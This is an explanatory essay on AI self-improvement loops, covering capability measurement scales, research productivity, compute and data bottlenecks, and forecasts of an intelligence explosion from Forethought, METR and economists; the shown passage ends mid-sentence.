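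Equal steps in the logarithm of the time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold steps.

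Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score based on its successes and failures, without converting the score into human time. After they adjusted its unit and zero point, the score nearly matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore show ability on something close to a log-odds scale, much as the ECI does. This would make the chart's straight line good evidence of steady gains in ability, but weaker evidence that the length of task a model can handle has doubled at regular intervals.

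A doubling on any of these scales also has no fixed practical value. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

### Results that survive a change of scale

The strength of the self-improvement loop does not depend on the capability scale. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms raise capability and capability raises research effort, so the loop's strength is the product of the two elasticities. Changing the scale changes both elasticities but not their product. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and estimate that on this scale 1% more efficiency yields about 6.5% more capability. If one extra ECI point raised research effort by 10%, an invented figure, the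 second elasticity would be about 0.1 and the product about 0.65.

If capability is measured by the ECI itself, at a level of 150, the same 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, or 0.043%. A 1% rise in the ECI is 1.5 points, which raises research effort by 15%. Multiplying 0.043 by 15 gives 0.65 again. Capability is an intermediate step in the calculation, so its scale cancels out. The result still depends on the scale used for efficiency, but efficiency at least has a physical meaning.

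Forethought's 2026 paper shows that singular growth, in which a measure passes every finite level before a fixed date, also remains singular when the measure is replaced by its logarithm. Suppose A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. A reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it too passes every finite level before the end of the year. If a quantity grows without bound as a date approaches, its logarithm does too.

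Growth that is super-exponential in one measure can be slower than exponential in that measure's logarithm. Suppose a measure grows by about 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and its percentage growth rate keeps rising. Its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than an exponential, and the logarithm's percentage growth rate keeps falling. An analyst using the measure could therefore report super-exponential progress while another using its logarithm reported slowing percentage growth, and both would be correct.

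This matters for the dividing line at p = 1. A rising percentage growth rate on one measure does not establish that AI progress is explosive in any deeper sense. A finite-date singularity would be a more robust finding, but only if both measures can grow without limit.

Forethought's counter-example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI system does hour-long tasks and fails on 10% of them, so it averages ten hours between failures. If its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, the average rises to 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months the system never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. This growth is singular, with p = 2. Over the same ten months, the percentage of tasks done correctly rises linearly from 90% to 100%.

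Nothing dramatic happens in the tenth month. Forethought calls an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. The best-known example is the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from their coordinates.

METR's time horizon could behave the same way. METR accepts there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon must therefore grow super-exponentially at some point if anyone builds such a system. But a 50% horizon becomes infinite once a system succeeds on at least half of the tasks at every length. Forethought notes that a system could do this and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, because the benchmark does not test for them.

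### Narrow and broad capability

A single index can also obscure the difference between skills that help AI improve itself and skills that are useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. In their model, broad capability benefits from better algorithms but does not help to find them, so only narrow capability appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration of algorithmic efficiency.

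Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain raises it. If the loops add up to 1.1, as in the earlier example, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7% with each doubling of efficiency. But suppose the effect of efficiency on broad capability weakens by 0.3% for each 1% gain in efficiency. Adding this change, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "superelasticity", to the sum of the loops gives 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 13% with each doubling of efficiency, even though the algorithms are improving at an accelerating rate.

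Broad capability can also accelerate while the growth rate of efficiency falls. If the loops add up to 0.9 but the effect on broad capability strengthens by 0.2%, the total is 1.1, and broad capability accelerates for as long as the strengthening lasts.

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in narrow areas. Software, games, mathematics and much of the work on algorithms give quick, clear feedback on whether an answer is right. Messier work may depend on data that AI companies do not have. There is already some evidence of such a gap between skills. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a simplification. A system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost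 everything.

The superelasticity depends on the scale used to measure broad capability. Replacing broad capability with its logarithm changes the superelasticity but not the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capability by its economic value, which at least gives the scale a unit and a zero that people outside AI research can understand.

### Making "linear progress" testable

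Nathan Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", but whether that is true depends on how capability is measured. A straight line on the ECI would support his claim, while the time horizons of the same models could count against it.

To make a claim about the shape of capability growth testable, a forecaster has to specify the measure, whether the claim concerns the measure itself or its logarithm, which systems count, the period, and how large a departure would refute the claim. For example, they could predict that the highest general ECI score among public models will rise by six points, give or take two, in each of the next four half-years. Gains of 5, 7, 10 and 14 points would refute this prediction.

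The margin needs to be fixed in advance, because noisy data can easily look like a bend. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. It usually caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months when noise was moderate, but it also falsely detected acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

Anyone making a claim about the self-improvement loop must also report how computing power and staff changed. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that ten more ECI points take about 4.7 times as much effective computing power (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). A straight line on the ECI could therefore come from a company multiplying its chips every year, with little contribution from the loop.

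Claims about speed can avoid the choice of scale. Forethought gives the example of AI assistance that produces ten years of human-only progress each year. This means the same thing in Elo, odds or any other measure that ranks systems in the same order, because it compares only when systems reach each level of capability. But nobody can observe when human researchers working alone would have reached those levels.

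## Why might self-improvement slow down or stop?

An obstacle can lower the constant k, which slows a self-improvement loop without changing the shape of its path. It can also lower the exponent p, which changes the shape, or set a ceiling. Early measurements may not show which of these has happened. The loop with p = 1.1 and k = 1 reached 165 after four years. If an obstacle halves k, the loop reaches only 9.3 in that time, and if it lowers p to 0.9 instead, the loop reaches 29. The loop with the lower p stays ahead until year ten, when both reach 1,024. The loop with the halved k then moves ahead and passes every finite level before the end of year twenty. A ceiling of 1,000 would stop both loops, though it might have little visible effect in the first four years.

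### Harder research

Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, an effect represented by β in Jones's equation. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how strong this effect has been in several parts of the US economy. It defines research productivity as a field's percentage growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. That number is research and development spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives how many of them the money could have hired. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay constant, and a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

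Bloom and colleagues (2020, *American Economic Review*) found that research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

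The table gives four of their estimates of β and the exponents that follow from them in Jones's equation if, as Bloom and colleagues assume, twice as many researchers do twice as much research (λ = 1).

| Field | Annual fall in research productivity | β | p with a fixed human staff | p if AI supplies all the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Sales of listed firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
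| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Corn yields (lower estimate) | 6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have by far the smallest β. Their research productivity fell by 7% a year while chip density grew by 35% a year, which gives a β of 0.2 (7/35). Productivity fell so fast because chip companies expanded their research rapidly.

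A fully automated loop would explode if AI research were like chip design, but would stay sublinear if it were like the economy as a whole. Neither value of β transfers directly to AI, because β depends on the unit of progress. If Bloom and colleagues had measured the square root of chip density, their β would have been 0.4. The right unit for a self-improvement loop is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and none of these fields has an equivalent. β can also change as a field matures. Research productivity in some areas of cancer medicine rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and AI research may be young enough that such a phase is still to come or has only recently ended.

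The sign of β probably does carry over. Clancy reviews the debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable consensus about what the data show, given a particular way of measuring progress. Bloom and colleagues measure it as percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Harder research raises β and lowers p by the same amount, but it doesn't put a ceiling on progress. With a fixed staff, the yearly increase in chip density would still have grown (p = 0.8), though the percentage growth rate would have fallen.

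### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the stock of chips were fixed during self-improvement, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same capacity for experiments.

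How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Bakers and ovens are complements, since a hundred bakers sharing one oven produce little more bread than two bakers would. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

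Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of research labour and one of computing power. The two count equally and together give one unit of research effort. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows but computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 units of labour | 100 units of labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
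| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the loop had an exponent of 1.1 when labour was the only input. If σ is 2, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, so the chip shortage slows the loop but leaves the exponent at 1.1. If σ is 1, effort grows only with the square root of labour, and the exponent drops to 0.8. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a cap and the exponent falls towards 0.5, its value for a fixed human staff. Even with research effort capped, capability would still rise by more each year as long as β is below 1. But percentage growth could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that fairly implausible.

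Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, during which computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should then buy far more of it per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in research computing power per employee. That makes σ about 2.6, so the two inputs look like strong substitutes.

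Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading models grow, researchers need larger experiments to test whether an idea works at full scale. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before. The estimate of σ under this specification is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

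Both estimates use the same spending history, in which the companies devoted a growing share of their money to computing power. If the relevant price is that of a calculation, it was falling, and the companies were replacing expensive people with cheap chips. If the relevant price is that of a full-scale experiment, it was rising faster than wages, and the companies kept buying experiments because they could not use people instead.

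The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they divided each company's training computing power by three, following a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This method assumes that the number of full-scale experiments is constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final runs. The first estimate is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, even though σ is now below 1 instead of above it.

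Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose essay Whitfill and Wu cite, doubts that a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion. He argues, among other things, that abundant AI researchers would waste fewer experiments, because they could choose them more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off improvement like this speeds up the loop but does not change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI systems would have to keep getting better at saving experimental compute, for instance by learning to draw the same conclusions from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, then at a ten-thousandth.

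Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This is true at a given level of capability, but Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the leading model by the same factor, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of experiments at the frontier.

His other main reply is that the cap on research effort may be too high to matter for a long time. In the example above, the cap is 2 when σ is 0.5, but it would be 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Caps that high allow a great deal of progress, but growth may not accelerate. If labour and computing power count equally, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent starts at 0.8 and declines, so the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, however high the cap is.

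### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in very large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much computing power the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains would be a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

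They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to about 10²² calculations, roughly the typical training run for a notable AI model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered improved efficiency 3,360-fold in total. For a run about a million times smaller, the gain is only about 20-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data together account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale.

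An algorithm like this can produce years of measured progress without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, a design they credit with a constant twofold efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer. As the training runs grow, efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary Transformer. Some of the historical progress attributed to better algorithms may therefore have come from companies buying more chips.

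A loop with fixed computing power would lose the part of algorithmic progress that depends on growth in training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is mostly sceptical of bottlenecks but treats this one as a serious threat. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without that growth, the return to research is half the usual estimate. A return of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to accelerate. In the extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues, where an algorithm is useful only up to the size of the training run, a fixed supply of chips would limit how capable AI could become.

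A fixed supply of chips would also make good new algorithms harder to recognise, because a design that would be far better in a huge training run may look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and politics among the things that could limit the supply of chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

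Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because those were the ones they looked for. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to study how to get more out of a small training run. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to study this, as university laboratories do today. Nobody yet knows how much progress such a search would bring.

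The numbers from Gundlach and colleagues are also uncertain. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate far beyond it to get the figure for 2023. That figure depends heavily on how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, which might scale better with the same effort. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.

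### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AI may speed up some parts of AI research and hardly touch others. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting training into two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 1, and AI improves only the second. At first, each uses one unit of computing power, so the total is 2 and A is 0.5. However efficient the second process becomes, the first still uses one unit, so A can never exceed 1.

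| A₂ | Total cost | A | Effect on A of a 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

The last column shows one link in the feedback loop, because AI must raise overall efficiency to become more capable. The loop weakens as this link weakens. Suppose A₂ doubles in the first year, rises eightfold in the second and 32-fold in the third. Overall efficiency goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.94 and 0.998. It grows by 33% in the first year and 41% in the second, which would look like the start of an explosion, but by only 6% in the third.

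The result is a growth spurt. The ceiling is fixed only while A₁ is, and doubling A₁ would double the ceiling. After a spurt, overall progress depends on how fast people, or later AI systems, can improve the neglected process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in designing a new architecture. Testing a new architecture may require a large training run, so the neglected process could easily be the one that also depends on scarce chips.

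A single process can also have little room for improvement. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still improve much further. An AI system that quickly doubles a kernel's speed has shown skill, but we can infer little from this about how long such gains can continue.

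METR tested AI agents on a related task, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then gain little from searching longer. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed. The result is more direct evidence about spending more money on the same model than about building a better one.

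### Data limits

AI systems learn from data, so self-improvement cannot continue for long if the right data run out. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity (more examples of the same kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills that the existing data leave out).

Gaps in training data may delay the start of self-improvement. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiment to run. If training on one research task does little for performance on others, companies may have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

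Forethought expects the quantity of data to cause little trouble once AI does the research. Part of improving algorithms is making them need less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality is a bigger problem. So far, companies have improved their data mainly by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from software that people wrote, all of which draw on skills people already have. Above what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training a successor on the result. This ceiling does not limit capability, because reinforcement learning can already produce data above it, though at a higher cost.

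Forethought's other concern is a "paradigm tax". Today's models are good at working with the Transformer because millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs explain or use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such library will exist for it. A person could learn the new method from a few papers, but current models need far more examples, so the system might be worse at using its own invention than at using the technique it replaced. It could generate a new library or find a way to learn from fewer examples, but either would take time and computing power.

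Forethought argues that both problems slow self-improvement but don't change whether it accelerates. Suppose three successive generations would take 12, 10 and 8.3 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 15 and 12.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the time an explosion takes.

This conclusion depends on the delay being the same at every stage. If the delay grew from 20% to 50% and then 90% as the research moved further from anything people had written about, the generations would take 14.4, 15 and 15.8 months, so progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought expects the delay to shrink instead, because a system that has learned to master new ideas from a few examples no longer faces it. But Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved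 so far, so its argument relies on a kind of progress with little track record.

Past progress may also have depended more on human data than forecasts assume. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in open training data, from a small collection of web pages in 2019 to large, filtered collections in 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also warns that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality. If so, the measured return to research partly reflects how easy it was to sort and copy what people had already produced. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text was probably a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data companies create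 for later stages of training, because AI systems could help produce it.

Forethought accepts that this could make its forecasts too aggressive, but points to evidence that the effect is small. In many areas, the best training data are already close to the level of top human experts. If data quality were about to become a severe constraint, progress in those areas should have begun to slow, and Forethought thinks it plausibly hasn't.

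## How could self-improvement accelerate, and how far?

Harder research, scarce chips and limited data all slow a self-improvement loop, but none of them rules out acceleration. A loop accelerates if each gain in capability makes the AI sufficiently better at producing the next one. Philosophers first argued about this in general terms, and economists have since tried to quantify it.

### The proportionality thesis

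*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides Good's argument into three stages. First, people build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. AI more intelligent than anyone alive comes next, followed by AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last stage depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, under which a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers allowed decades for each of the later two stages. He set aside cases in which a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the machines from using their abilities.

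If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in just over seven generations and grows a thousandfold in about 73. At two years per generation, the thousandfold gain would take nearly 150 years. So even if the thesis is true, a fast explosion also needs short generations.

According to a *Summary* of the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chalmers's evidence is that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. For example, the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's work led to computers.

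Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that an explosion needs growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. The Turing example concerns one small step near the human level, so it is poor evidence about much later steps. Thorstad cites world population as a historical warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

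Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

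The computing evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gain that is linear on one scale, such as Elo in chess, can be exponential on another. The evidence on ideas shows that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder fast enough to stop a self-improvement loop. Thorstad cites Moore's law as an example of falling research productivity, yet for chip density, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an exponent p of 1.8 if AI supplied all the labour. Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to answer, because neither a few years of fast progress nor an argument that covers only the first few generations can meet it.

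### More researchers on the same chips

The best-known recent argument for acceleration is in a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. It starts at the point where AI can do every task in AI software research, and assumes that the supply of chips then stops growing. The argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, because the AI systems doing the research can become more numerous without becoming cleverer.

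Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this to rise to many millions of copies within a few years. As soon as its model was good enough to do research, a company could therefore put a huge number of copies to work on the chips it already had.

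The first such staff might get less done than the number of copies suggests. An early system might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect better software to reduce this thinking time soon afterwards. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that the extra labour might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

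That jump in speed could happen only once. After that, progress keeps accelerating only if the return to research, r, is above 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The equation gives infinite progress after 81 days, though Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears its physical limits.

Their example assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If doubling the staff raised the pace by only 23%, the next three doublings after the first would take 26, 23 and 20 days, and the equation would reach infinity after about 232 days. Tadepalli's objection, that no number of weak researchers can replace a strong one, also applies.

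Training time is another obstacle, because if each new model takes months to train, ideas from faster research may go unused until the next run. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it can use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They consider an explosion on fixed chips "at least decently likely", though their rough range for r in that case, 0.5 to 2, includes values that would produce an explosion and values that would not.

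### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this argument into a simulation. It begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company's chips stay the same, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The simulation needs four inputs:

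| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the research pace from one doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of five AI researchers to estimate the initial speed-up. The researchers' answers implied that software progress would become about ten times as fast, while a simple economic model gave a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. To estimate the return to research, they started with a figure from computer vision and made five adjustments, several of which were largely guesswork.

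The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ calculations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher might take 10²⁸ to train. Matching human learning would then be an improvement of 4 orders of magnitude, or anywhere from 2 to 6 given the uncertainty. They think software could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude after that, partly because people learn from so little data. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, but by their count it takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Nobody has yet recorded an efficiency gain close to the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

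The simulation proceeds one software doubling at a time. If q is the last input in the table, each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(q(1/r − 1))

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. With r = 1.2 and q = 0.3, the next doubling takes 3.4% less time, which makes growth only slightly faster than exponential (p = 1.05). The simulation lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. In the median case, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and each doubling then takes longer than the last.

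Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation repeatedly with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart. They attribute half of a normal year's AI progress to gains from chips, so with chips fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

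We can check how much of this result comes from the feedback loop by removing the loop. If the initial speed-up simply continued, with no acceleration, slowdown or limits, three years of AI progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. The range from 2 to 32, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale as in the simulation, gives these chances:

| Progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up stays constant |
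|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the loop barely changes the chances, because runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down or reach the limits. The 60% figure is therefore mostly a judgement about how much faster research becomes on the first day of full automation. The loop matters far more for short bursts, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months and makes ten years' progress possible.

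The results barely changed when Davidson and Houlden required training runs in their simulation to shorten as progress sped up. When they modelled a gradual build-up to full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but they also used a higher return to research and more distant limits.

Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers. Holding chips fixed makes the forecast cautious, because companies would probably keep adding them. But the simulation also assumes that research labour and computing power have an elasticity of substitution of 1. If labour is a poorer substitute for computing power than this, progress would slow sooner. Their broad conclusion is that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

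### Feedback through chips and the economy

AI could also help to design better chips and produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. But chip production requires factories, so each pass of that loop would probably take much longer than a pass of the software loop.

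In the network model of Davidson and colleagues (2026), AI takes over a share of the tasks in each sector of the economy, including research. This raises output directly and speeds up research, which raises output again. Part of the extra output then goes toward computing power to run more AI workers.

Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. If each dollar returned 80 cents and people reinvested all of it, the returns would be 80 cents, 64 cents, 51 cents and so on, totaling only four dollars. If each dollar returned $1.10, each return would be larger than the last.

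Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would be enough to double long-run growth. They also estimate that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

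Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years when all software research and 5% of other work are automated, but it leaves out bottlenecks. The model assumes that more output on automated tasks can keep making up for a shortage on tasks that only people can do, which is also why its threshold is as low as 13%. If such substitution is harder, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

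Even without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to diverge, as Davidson and colleagues point out. The six-year result depends on fully automating software research, a much stronger condition than automating 13% of tasks.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

The infinities in these models come from equations in which improvement is continuous. In real AI development, improvement comes in rounds, because researchers have to design, build and test a better system before it can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in his 2026 paper for Forethought that improving in rounds changes which loops can reach infinity at a finite date.

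If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at 1 and with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A instead grows by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. In this case A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of fixed-length rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

We can't tell the two cases apart by their doubling time. In the yearly example, A doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, so the average doubling time falls from twelve months to about one month. It keeps shrinking towards zero even though each round still takes a year.

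Under Ord's singularity theorem, a self-improvement loop must meet two conditions to reach infinite capability at a finite date. The time per generation must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations take a finite total time, and capability must grow without limit. Otherwise, either only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, or capability stays below some finite level. When the total time is finite, even equal gains per generation are enough to take capability past every finite level by the end of that time.

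The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of improving computers, so that each doubling also doubled the speed at which they thought. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on:

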